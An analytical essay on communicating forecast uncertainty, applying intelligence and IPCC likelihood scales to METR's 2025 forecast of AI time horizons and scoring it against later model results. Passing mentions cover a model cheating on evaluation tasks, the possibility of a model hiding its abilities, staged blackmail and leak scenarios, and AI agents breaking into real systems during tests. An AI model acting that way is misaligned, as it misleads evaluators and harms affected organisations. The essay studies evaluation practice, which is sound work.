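The agencies never adopted Kent's chart, but they now have an official scale. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them, included it in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive requires analysts who express a likelihood in words to use one of seven terms or its listed synonym. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has its own scale.

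| Term in Directive 203 | Directive 203 | IPCC | Kent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–99% | 99–100% ("virtually certain") | 87–99% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% | no such step |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% | 63–87% ("probable") |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | 33–66% | 40–60% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% | 20–40% ("probably not") |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% | no such step |
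| Almost no chance | 1–5% | 0–1% ("exceptionally unlikely") | 2–12% ("almost certainly not") |

The IPCC's ranges overlap, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". The ranges in Directive 203 share only their endpoints. This difference matters when a reader trained on one scale reads a forecast written using another scale or no scale at all.

In its November 2025 evaluation, METR judged that OpenAI's models were "unlikely" to speed up AI research more than tenfold within six months, and called rogue replication "very unlikely". METR defined neither term. On the directive's scale, "unlikely" means 20–45% and "very unlikely" means 5–20%. On the IPCC's, they mean less than 33% and less than 10%. A 20–45% chance of such a speedup would be hard to reconcile with METR's conclusion that the overall risk was "very low".

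Verbal scales are weakest at the low end, where upper-bound forecasts usually lie. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) points out that a "remote" chance could be one in a hundred or one in a million. Cold War estimates regularly called a Soviet attack unlikely, which did little to help policymakers tell a yearly risk of 1% from one of 0.01%. Even the directive's lowest step covers a fivefold range, from 1% to 5%, so a planner needs METR's actual figure of 2.5% and not only the term for that step.

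### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence is how good the evidence for that probability is. Anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. An analyst who has barely looked at an election might also give a candidate a 50% chance, but with low confidence.

ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, to keep the two distinct. The rule followed years of confusion between them. Friedman and Zeckhauser found that the 2007 estimate on Iran explained the distinction in its front matter but then used "confidence" 19 times to convey probability. The estimate never gave both a likelihood and a confidence level for the same judgment.

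Their example of the problem is the judgment in the estimate that Iran was "unlikely" to enrich enough uranium for a weapon by 2013. That could mean a 10% chance or a 40% chance, and the analysts could have held either view with high or low confidence. A planner would respond differently to each of the four combinations. A 10% chance based on good information will probably still be about 10% next month, while one based on speculation may change as soon as somebody investigates further.

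The government's National Intelligence University (NIU) reviewed how agencies used confidence levels in a paper with information up to April 2019. It found that even after the 2015 rule, agencies used different criteria for the levels and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. One option it considered was to replace confidence levels altogether.

The NIU paper also has an example that shows how hard the distinction is. It calls it nonsensical to write that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow and add that confidence in this judgment is low. Yet in 2007 Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, gave President George W. Bush a very similar judgment about a reactor in Syria. He had no doubt that it was part of a weapons programme, but he could offer that judgment only with low confidence because his analysts could not find the programme's other parts. Bush decided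 not to strike. Hayden's statement made sense because his certainty came from what he already believed about Syria, and he let Bush know this by stating that his confidence was low.

*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017), which recounts this episode, proposes replacing the single confidence level with three pieces of information: how reliable the evidence is (how far the judgment depends on the case itself rather than on the analyst's prior beliefs), how widely reasonable people could differ about the probability, and how much the judgment might change with further work. The IPCC already does part of this by rating the quality of the evidence and the extent of expert agreement separately.

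Friedman and Zeckhauser tested the idea on 223 national security professionals, most of them military officers, at the National War College in 2016. Each read about three invented decisions: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. The researchers randomly varied the stated probability by 15 percentage points and set each of the three kinds of confidence to one of two values. Each kind separately affected how the officials judged the decisions. In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online, without special training, could tell the three kinds apart when making political forecasts. These results suggest that readers could handle three short statements, although answers about invented cases are not real decisions.

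*Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* reports experiments in which statements about confidence made people think about how much somebody knows, while statements about likelihood made them think about chance and frequency. This is a further reason to write "a 2.5% chance" in a forecast rather than "97.5% confidence".

### What readers take from words and numbers

Publishing a scale does not ensure that readers will use it. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por asked volunteers to read sentences from an IPCC report and state the probability each one conveyed. The volunteers' answers were less extreme than the IPCC's definitions, even when they had the definitions in front of them.

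In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the exercise with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Laypeople again placed the terms closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their readings moved closer to the official meaning when the sentence gave the numerical range beside the word. An evaluator who writes "very unlikely" should therefore expect many readers to imagine a higher probability than intended, and should put the figure in the same sentence instead of in a glossary. These experiments tested the general public on climate change, so the size of the effect may differ for officials who read about AI.

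Organisations could also choose better words. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues built scales from the meanings people already give to the terms, and readers understood these scales better than the official ones. Such a scale would help AI evaluators who have to use words, but it would still group together the small probabilities that matter most to them.

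Rounding a forecast to a word also makes it less accurate. Friedman and four co-authors tested this in 2018 with 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world politics. They rounded each numerical probability to a step on a coarser scale, including the scale American analysts use, and the forecasts consistently became less accurate.

The standard measure of accuracy in such tournaments is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. If the right probability is $p$ and the reader uses $q$ instead, the expected score worsens by

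$$(q-p)^2.$$

Reading a 22% chance as 32.5%, the middle of "unlikely", worsens a tournament score by about 0.011. Reading a 1% chance as 3%, the middle of "almost no chance", worsens it by only 0.0004. But the second mistake triples the expected loss that a planner calculates, while the first raises it by about half. Rounding small probabilities of great harm therefore does more damage than a tournament score suggests.

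Evaluators may be able to show a range without losing much of their readers' trust. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments on this, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the text said that the true figure might be higher or lower instead of giving a numerical range. The experiments concerned facts such as official statistics, and a forecast of danger may be more contentious.

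### The 65,000 deaths of 2009

The public can easily mistake a worst case for a prediction if it comes without a probability or a central estimate. In July 2009, British health officials told hospitals and local services to plan for up to 65,000 deaths from swine flu. They assumed that 30% of the population of about 61 million would fall ill and that 0.35% of those people would die, which gives roughly 64,000 deaths.

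Officials called the figure of 65,000 deaths a "reasonable worst case", and the low end of their planning range was about 3,100. Newspapers put the 65,000 in their headlines. The government cut the figure to 19,000 in September and to 1,000 in October. According to the official review led by Dame Deirdre Hine, 457 people in the United Kingdom had died by the end of the pandemic, about 1/140 of the original figure.

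The planning figure of 65,000 deaths may have been reasonable despite the low death toll, because in July nobody knew how deadly the virus was. But the figure came with no probability, so nobody can say whether it was too cautious. It also combined a high death rate with a high rate of illness.

Hine judged that the response had been proportionate and effective overall, and recommended that ministers decide early in a pandemic how to keep the response in proportion to the risk. But in 2011 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee blamed the phrase "reasonable worst case" for sensational reporting, and asked the government to make the public familiar with "most probable" scenarios as well. I think the committee was right. If the July announcement had given a central estimate first, and then the worst-case figure of 65,000 with a rough probability, it would have served hospitals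 just as well and been much harder to report as a prediction.

### Building the report line by line

A report on an AI capability should start with an event that somebody else could check, such as a 50% time horizon above a stated number of hours on a stated set of tasks. "A dangerous level of autonomy" is too vague to check. Few readers know what 20 hours of software work looks like, so examples help. METR lists rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it, and writing a program that works out when and where to stargaze.

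The report also has to connect the event to the danger. METR does this for the tenfold speed-up of research by arguing that, at least in some areas, reviewing and correcting AI-written code takes more than a tenth of the time that writing it would. If review takes 12% of that time, work in those areas can speed up at most about eightfold (1/0.12). A tenfold speed-up would therefore need AI that people hardly have to check, and METR did not expect AI to be that reliable by April 2026.

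The estimate should give the exact day to which its bound applies. METR says that its assessment covers the next six months, but gives its bound of 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026. Six months after the model's release on 19 November would be 19 May. On a curve that reproduces METR's figure for 19 April, the bound would have grown to about 15 hours by then. This is still below METR's 20-hour ceiling, but a reader who applied the April figure to the whole period would understate the bound.

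The central estimate and the upper bound belong in adjacent sentences, and the bound should appear with its probability. METR published no central forecast for April, but the two past trends suggest about 7 hours.

ODNI requires analysts to state any assumption their argument depends on and to explain what follows if it is wrong. When a numerical forecast is conditional on an assumption, the most useful explanation gives the chance that the assumption is wrong and the overall chance of exceeding the bound once that possibility is included.

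For confidence, the three statements that Friedman and Zeckhauser propose are more informative than "moderate". The one about new information can determine when to act. When officials told President Obama in autumn 2010 that Osama bin Laden might be living in a compound in Pakistan, he asked for more intelligence. By the following spring, they had run out of feasible ways to get it, and the risk that the people inside would leave was growing. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that this change was decisive, although the evidence was still inconclusive. An AI developer likewise has reason to wait for more evidence only if it can run a better test soon.

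A report should put judgments about intent on a separate line from the capability estimate, so that readers can use the estimate without them. METR did not assess the alignment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but it ran three staged scenarios in which the model could commit murder, blackmail someone or leak information. The model took the harmful action in none of the 30 runs. At the 95% confidence level, this rules out only rates of harmful action above about 10%, and only in scenarios like these.

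Dissenting views should be reported with a probability and a reason. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at 95%, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. When Obama asked why they differed, Morell explained that the team trusted its methods after recent successes, while the mistakes over Iraq's weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. Reporting only the average, 78%, would have hidden this reason for the disagreement. The space given to dissent matters too. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that the 2002 estimate on Iraq had 42 paragraphs supporting its main judgment and a two-paragraph box disputing it.

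Readers also need to know what the author has left out and who could have changed the text. METR disclosed OpenAI's right to approve its text and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

The last line lists the developments that would change the estimate, which ODNI calls indicators. They work best when they are specific enough for an outsider to notice. For example, a reader can watch for a measured horizon above a certain level before a certain date, but "faster progress than expected" is too vague.

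### METR's forecast, rewritten

Here is METR's November 2025 forecast in this form. Entries marked "illustrative" are invented or come from the rough calculations above, and METR did not publish them. The short statement at the top is for everyone, and the table is for readers who want to check it or plan around it.

> On 19 April 2026, OpenAI's most capable model is expected to complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person about 7 hours (illustrative). There is a 2.5% chance that this figure will exceed 13½ hours if progress follows past trends, and about a 7% chance (illustrative) after allowing for a break in the trend. METR judges that even 20 hours would be too little for either of the dangers it examined. METR did not assess what the model would choose to do.

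| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | An OpenAI model, released or internal, has a 50% time horizon above 13½ hours on METR's software tasks |
| Danger threshold | Somewhere above 20 hours; METR gives no estimate of how far above |
| Date | 19 April 2026 (the day is illustrative) |
| Central estimate | About 7 hours (illustrative) |
| Upper bound | About 13½ hours, with a 2.5% chance of a higher value |
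| Conditions | No exceptional algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power; OpenAI's assurances are true; the model did not hide its abilities |
| Chance that they fail | 10% for a break in the trend, with half of such breaks exceeding the bound (illustrative); no figure for the other conditions |
| Overall chance of exceeding the bound | About 7% (illustrative) |
| Evidence | Several years of trend data, but only eight months of forward projections and very few tasks longer than 20 hours |
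| Range of opinion | Most methods of extrapolation that METR considered give an upper bound below 20 hours |
| Effect of new information | Large: a set of longer tasks could move the bound by several hours (illustrative) |
| Intent | Not assessed; no harmful action in 30 staged runs |
| Dissent | None reported |
| Withheld | Confidential information from OpenAI that METR used to support its 20-hour ceiling |
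| What would change the estimate | An OpenAI model with a measured horizon above 10½ hours before 19 February 2026 (illustrative), or evidence that one of OpenAI's assurances was false |

The rewriting makes gaps in METR's prose easier to see. Most importantly, METR doesn't give the chance of a trend-break and is vague about the danger threshold. Readers can learn little from "None reported" under dissent unless the evaluator also says whether it asked anyone to disagree.

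A report can set out several outcomes and their probabilities in a single figure. A 1990 American intelligence estimate on the crisis in the Soviet Union did this with four scenarios for the next year, giving each a rough probability and two or three explanatory points. Friedman and Zeckhauser found that it was the only one of 379 declassified estimates to give numerical probabilities for more than two outcomes. Only 16 of the 379 contained any numerical probabilities, and 200 discussed a single possibility without explaining the alternatives.

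### The same forecast as a chart

A chart of the bound alone has the same fault as the swine flu headline, because readers will take the only line as the expected path. The chart should show a central line and an upper line, with the probability of exceeding the upper line written next to it. The table gives values for such a chart. Only the upper value for April is METR's. The rest of the upper line follows a curve that passes close to that value, and the central line runs midway between the two past trends.

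| Date | Central path (illustrative) | Upper path |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | 3 h 32 min | 7 h 23 min (illustrative) |
| 19 February 2026 | 5 h 22 min | 10 h 37 min (illustrative) |
| 19 April 2026 | 7 h | 13 h 25 min |

Both lines start above the 2 hours 42 minutes that METR measured in November because they include METR's 60-day allowance for internal models. The upper line also allows for measurement error. A label on the chart should explain this, or readers will think the forecast disagrees with the test result.

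The chart also needs to show the limit of what METR's tasks could measure, which was about 10 hours, or 15½ hours without the faulty tasks. A designer could shade the area up to 10 hours, use a lighter shade up to 15½ and leave the rest white. The upper line rises above 10 hours in early February. After that, a model could exceed the bound without METR's full set of tasks clearly showing it, so finding no breach would be only weak evidence that the bound had held.

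The choice of vertical axis can make the gap between the central and upper values look misleadingly small or large. METR plots horizons on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same height. On a logarithmic axis from 1 minute to 32 hours, the gap for April takes up less than a tenth of the height, so the bound hardly seems to matter. On a linear axis from 0 to 20 hours, the same gap takes up about a third of the height. A logarithmic axis is better for judging whether growth is steady, but a planner who has to prepare for one date needs the two values printed at the ends of the lines.

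### Do precise numbers feign knowledge?

One of Kent's colleagues accused him of trying to give language a "bogus precision". That objection applies to "13 hours 25 minutes", which looks like a measurement even though another defensible scoring rule could move it by several hours. Rounding it to 13½ hours, or even "about 13", would lose nothing that a planner needs.

The objection is a much weaker argument against using numbers at all. An analyst who chooses between "unlikely" and "very unlikely" already has a rough probability in mind, but the reader can't tell from the word what it is. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest rounding most probabilities to the nearest five percentage points and using finer steps for small ones. The analyst then reports doubt about the evidence in the statement of confidence.

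*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) found that national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. This contradicts critics' fear that numbers make officials too ready to act. But when the professionals had to estimate the probabilities themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse, especially among the poorer forecasters.

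Probabilities that come from judgment can be overconfident. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgments by nearly 2,000 national security officials. When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 58% of the time. An AI evaluator who feels 97.5% sure of an upper bound may be similarly overconfident. METR's 2.5% comes from resampling data, but a probability for trend-breaks would have to come largely from judgment.

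Forecasters can show the uncertainty in such a figure by giving a range and carrying it through the calculation. If the chance of a trend-break is between 5% and 20%, and half of all breaks exceed the bound, the overall chance of exceeding it is between about 5% and 12%. Planners can still use this range to decide when to act. One whose trigger is 5% would start preparing, while one whose trigger is 20% would wait.

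### Will anyone read the caveats?

The model report has 15 lines, and many readers will stop after the first few. Kent admitted that some readers would not notice careful wording however hard the writer tried. A list of caveats can also protect its author more than it helps readers, since the author can later point to whichever one turned out to matter.

ODNI requires a clear main message at the beginning, so the author has to decide which caveats belong there. A workable test is whether a caveat could change what the reader does. With the illustrative figures, allowing for a possible trend-break raises the chance of exceeding the bound above a 5% trigger, so that caveat belongs in the opening statement. OpenAI's review of METR's text affects how much to trust the result but does not change the figure by a known amount, so it can go in the table.

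Some caveats can be included in the estimate itself. If a report gives "about a 7% chance, allowing for a break in the trend", readers do not have to remember a separate warning about breakthroughs and computing power, or guess how much to add for them. The report should still show the 2.5% figure, which excludes that allowance, beside it so that readers who disagree about trend-breaks can redo the sum.

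A journalist or a minister's assistant may quote only one sentence of the opening statement, so the sentence that gives the bound should also give its probability. Anyone who wants to quote the bound alone then has to cut the probability deliberately. Without a probability, "OpenAI's models could reach 13½ hours by April" would be as misleading as the figure of 65,000 deaths was.

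## How earlier upper bounds turned out

METR gave a probability and a date, April 2026, for its upper bound of 13 hours 25 minutes. That date has passed, so readers can compare the bound with what OpenAI's models did. Nobody could do this for the Rumsfeld Commission's missile estimate, because it counted five years from a decision of unknown date. One forecast is still very little evidence about a method.

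### Scoring a bound

A 97.5% bound should fail about once in 40 independent forecasts. If METR's bounds actually failed one time in five, any single bound would still have an 80% chance of holding, so one success hardly distinguishes a bad method from a good one. A failure would be more informative, because the bad method is eight times as likely to produce one.

An evaluator would need 59 successful forecasts in a row to rule out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence. Making that many six-month forecasts one after another would take almost 30 years. Publishing many forecasts at once doesn't help much, because one surprising model can make them all fail.

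Counting failures also favours bounds that are uselessly high. "Below 1,000 hours by April" would have been safe, but no planner could have used it. Forecasters can instead use the quantile loss, which also penalises a bound for being too high. For a 97.5% bound $q$ and an outcome $y$, the loss is

$$L = \begin{cases} 0.975\,(y-q) & \text{if } y > q,\\ 0.025\,(q-y) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

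The penalty for each hour the outcome is above the bound is 39 times the penalty for each hour it is below. With METR's bound of 13.42 hours, the penalty is about 2.5 if the outcome is 16 hours and about 0.19 if it is 6 hours. With the 1,000-hour bound, an outcome of 6 hours would give a penalty of about 25, ten times the penalty for METR's bound being 2.6 hours too low.

With these weights, a forecaster minimizes expected loss by reporting the bound that they actually believe the outcome has a 2.5% chance of exceeding. If $P$ is the chance that the outcome exceeds the bound, raising the bound slightly changes the expected loss by $0.025 - P$ per hour, so raising it helps when $P$ is above 2.5% and hurts when $P$ is below 2.5%.

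However, one outcome can't show which of two bounds was better made, so the loss is useful only as an average over many forecasts. If the outcome is 6 hours, a reckless bound of 7 hours has a loss of only 0.025, which is lower than the loss for METR's bound, but if the outcome is 16 hours, its loss is 8.8.

### METR's bound for OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, a few weeks after METR's forecast. Lee writes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, which puts GPT-5.2 at about 6 hours. That is much longer than 2 hours 42 minutes, but below the illustrative upper path given earlier, which reached about 8 hours in mid-December.

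This result sets only a minimum for April, because OpenAI had four more months to improve its models. If the horizon had doubled every four months from GPT-5.2's 6 hours, it would have reached about 12½ hours by 19 April, just below the bound. METR also skips some releases and tracks only public models, whereas its forecast allowed for models that OpenAI was using internally. Internal models can be much better than public ones. Rodriguez reports that METR saw test scores for three internal models at Anthropic that were better than any the public had seen.

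METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol gives some idea of what OpenAI had internally in April, since it came about two months after the forecast date, in line with METR's 60-day allowance for internal models. With METR's usual scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of 11.3 hours, so this later model was still below the April bound. But the interval ran from 5 to 40 hours, and other ways of treating the model's cheating gave far higher figures.

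A further complication is that METR changed its task suite in January 2026. It more than doubled the number of long tasks, corrected or removed tasks that were confusing or easy to cheat on, moved to different testing software and re-estimated 14 models. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, although the model had not changed. Claude Opus 4.5's rose by only about 11%, from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes.

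Adjusting METR's bound by the same percentages raises it to between 15 and 21 hours on the new suite, which puts GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3 hours further below it. If the error in that 11.3-hour estimate is normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the model's true horizon was above the adjusted bound is between about one in six and one in three. So the bound probably held, although the evidence is weaker than a comparison of 6 hours with 13 would suggest. METR could have made the test cleaner by also running the later models on the November task set.

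The human completion times behind these figures are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

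An error of this kind matters little for scoring METR's bound, because if people really need twice as long for the tasks, both the forecast and the outcome double and the bound still holds. It matters much more for the comparison with danger, because METR's judgment that 20 hours is too little refers to the amount of work a person can do in that time. ErnestScribbler also suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could distort the trend itself. Testing this requires data that METR has not released.

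### The models that METR's forecast did not cover

Anthropic's models came closer to the figure in METR's forecast, and one probably passed it. They don't strictly test the forecast, though, because it covered only OpenAI.

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 changed after publication. Akimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, used the original value of 870 minutes (14½ hours), which is above the forecast's upper bound of 13 hours 25 minutes. A correction to METR's method in March lowered the estimate to just under 12 hours, which is within the bound. Someone scoring the forecast in February would therefore have recorded a breach that no longer held in April.

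Akimov compared the original value for Claude Opus 4.6 with METR's first estimate for GPT-5.2, 394 minutes, and calculated that the horizon had doubled in 49 days. He took this as a sign of a breakthrough at Anthropic. But two models from different companies are poor evidence for a growth rate, and Claude Opus 4.6 was only 1.43 standard deviations above his own fitted trend, a gap he described as within normal variation.

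Claude Mythos Preview was measured at "at least 16 hours" on the new suite, above METR's figure of 13 hours 25 minutes. But the forecast was made in the old suite's units. Dividing 16 hours by the same conversion factors gives 10 to 14½ hours on that suite, so even this model may not have exceeded METR's figure.

A forecast for the whole industry would also have started from a higher level. METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes soon after it measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes. Scaling up the bound by the ratio of these two measurements gives about 24 hours, so METR's method might have accounted for Anthropic's progress if METR had applied it to the best model available. But a government that read the OpenAI figure as a limit on AI in general would have been badly prepared.

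### Two faster estimates for hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had to revise its estimates for hacking twice within about half a year. Like METR, it measures tasks by how long human experts need to do them. *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, from Help Net Security, reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months, then shortened that estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than the faster trend implied.

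The November estimate would have misled a planner fairly quickly. A doubling time of 8 months means growth by a factor of 1.7 in six months and 2.8 in a year, while a doubling time of 4.7 months means factors of 2.4 and 5.9. A bound based on the slower trend would have needed a margin of 44% after six months, and more than 100% after a year, just to reach the faster trend's central forecast.

The February figure describes progress since late 2024, and most of that period had already passed by November. The revision was therefore at least partly a new estimate of past growth, not only a response to faster growth over the winter. Forecasters thus have a reason to vary the growth rate in their projections even when the trend looks steady.

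AISI's results can also understate the models' abilities. AISI limited the models to 2.5 million tokens per task, and the two newest still succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in that test. Without the limit, success rates would have been too high for AISI to calculate a horizon reliably. In a separate test, Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated seven-step attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done even once.

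AISI did not know whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. It also warned that its results do not show how models would perform against defended company systems. Both of its figures described a trend, and AISI did not present them as upper bounds. They were too low as central estimates, but neither shows how often a properly constructed upper bound would fail.

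### A low median and a high scenario

The Forecasting Research Institute asked an expert panel to forecast the best 80% horizon at the end of 2026, and the median answer was 3.4 hours. By May, METR had measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so another 10% growth in the remaining seven months would pass the median. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, puts the same model at about 4 hours on METR's 80% chart, which would mean that the best horizon had already passed it.

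One low median does not indicate a bad panel. It would be more useful to know what value the experts thought there was only a 2.5% chance of exceeding. Several other people also expected slower progress than occurred. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected the substantial acceleration it found at Anthropic.

By contrast, the fast scenario in *AI 2027* was too high, at least at first. Its steepest curve showed an 80% horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025, as a forum user pointed out under *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). GPT-5 reached 25 minutes that August, and The Decoder gives 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 near the end of the year. The curve was therefore almost nine times too high, or about three doublings.

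The same user could not see how any model would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon in 2025, and none did. But METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview the following May was more than seven times GPT-5's, although part of the rise may come from METR's new task suite. Progress had come close to the curve's December level about half a year late. When growth is fast, an error that looks enormous in hours of time horizon can be fairly small in months of delay, and a planner who needs time to prepare should care more about the delay.

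In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus is right that a model that fails half the time is unreliable, and he objects to drawing conclusions from the 50% horizon for that reason. He notes that the 80% horizon looks less ominous and that Claude Mythos Preview is not far off trend on the broader Epoch Capabilities Index. But the panel was asked about 80% success, and its median forecast still looks too low.

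### What happened in real work

In November 2025, METR expected benchmarks to overstate what AI agents could do. It observed that earlier agents could solve many hour-long coding problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In its early 2025 study of experienced open-source developers, AI tools brought little or no productivity gain, even on short tasks.

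A year later there is much more evidence, and most of it supports the same conclusion. METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues tests public models on work relevant to AI research. Newsroom America reports that models kept improving exponentially on some tasks, but failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and said that a fuller understanding needs much more work.

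METR also tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed, though METR considers this figure very uncertain. Six AI models started from the March 2026 record and could each spend up to $10,000 per run, enough for a gain of about 4% at the human rate. GPT-5.5 achieved about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise.

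METR's forecast covered OpenAI, and the best evidence on real work there is OpenAI's own estimate of how often its agents complete internal research tasks without help. The March 2026 figures are especially useful because they come from just before the date of METR's bound. The last two rows of the table are rough calculations that put METR's success curve through OpenAI's two results for each month, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

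| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 min | about 2 h 15 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 min | about 16 min |

In March, OpenAI's agents had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes on real research tasks, and METR's upper bound for April was 16 times as high.

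The table also helps assess how fast AI's abilities are growing. Naam argues that benchmarks overstate this growth as well as the level of ability, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies. The rough calculation supports his argument at 80%, where the horizon would take about a year and a half to double. But the 50% horizon doubled in about five months, close to METR's trend, so OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

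Two points for each month are too few to check the shape of the curve, and the 80% figures depend on extending it to much shorter tasks. The October value matches the 16 minutes that Naam calculates, but partly by luck, because he raises OpenAI's success rates to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and broken tools, while the table uses rates without that adjustment.

Success also varies greatly with the kind of work. OpenAI found that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run its models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. An average of these rates will understate some dangers and overstate others.

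### How much of the gap is real

Some of the gap between benchmarks and work comes from whose time is measured. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times as fast. A research task that takes an OpenAI employee 50 minutes might therefore take one of METR's testers more than 8 hours. That is still less than 13 hours 25 minutes, but the difference would be less than twofold instead of sixteenfold.

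The same correction shrinks the 33-fold gap that Naam reports at OpenAI and the 41-fold gap at Google. If the difference between experts and other programmers accounts for a factor of ten, models fall short by a factor of three or four. At one doubling every four months, that is a lag of six to eight months, provided the gap stays constant.

The data that make benchmark forecasts look too high also have a large gap. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company whose progress most surprised forecasters, because it has not released comparable figures. Google published results for only one period, which is not enough to calculate a growth rate.

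### Which way the errors run

Central benchmark forecasts made in late 2025 and early 2026 were mostly too low, including AISI's two growth estimates and probably the expert panel's median. The fast curve in *AI 2027*, however, was too high for 2025. The low forecasts are not independent errors, because Claude Mythos Preview alone accounts for much of the surprise. They justify a wider margin above the central estimate, particularly for the growth rate. They don't show that 97.5% bounds fail too often, since METR's is the only such bound tested here and it probably held.

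The evidence so far suggests that forecasts taken directly from benchmarks overestimate real-world ability. METR allowed for this in its judgments of danger, which have been reasonably accurate. It judged a tenfold speed-up of research within six months unlikely, and almost a year later it estimated that progress at Anthropic had only about doubled, though overall progress differs from the speed of individual researchers. METR had also called rogue replication very unlikely, and Claude Opus 4.7 later failed to earn any money in METR's test.

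The gap between a benchmark bound and what models do in practice probably depends on the capability. It can be large for automated research, which needs judgment about what to try, where models are weakest. Hacking is closer to what benchmarks measure, because an attacker can usually tell at once whether an intrusion has worked and try again if it hasn't. AI agents have also broken into real organisations' systems during tests that went wrong. Evaluators therefore have much less reason to discount a benchmark bound for hacking than one for automated research. AISI's forecasts for hacking were also too low.
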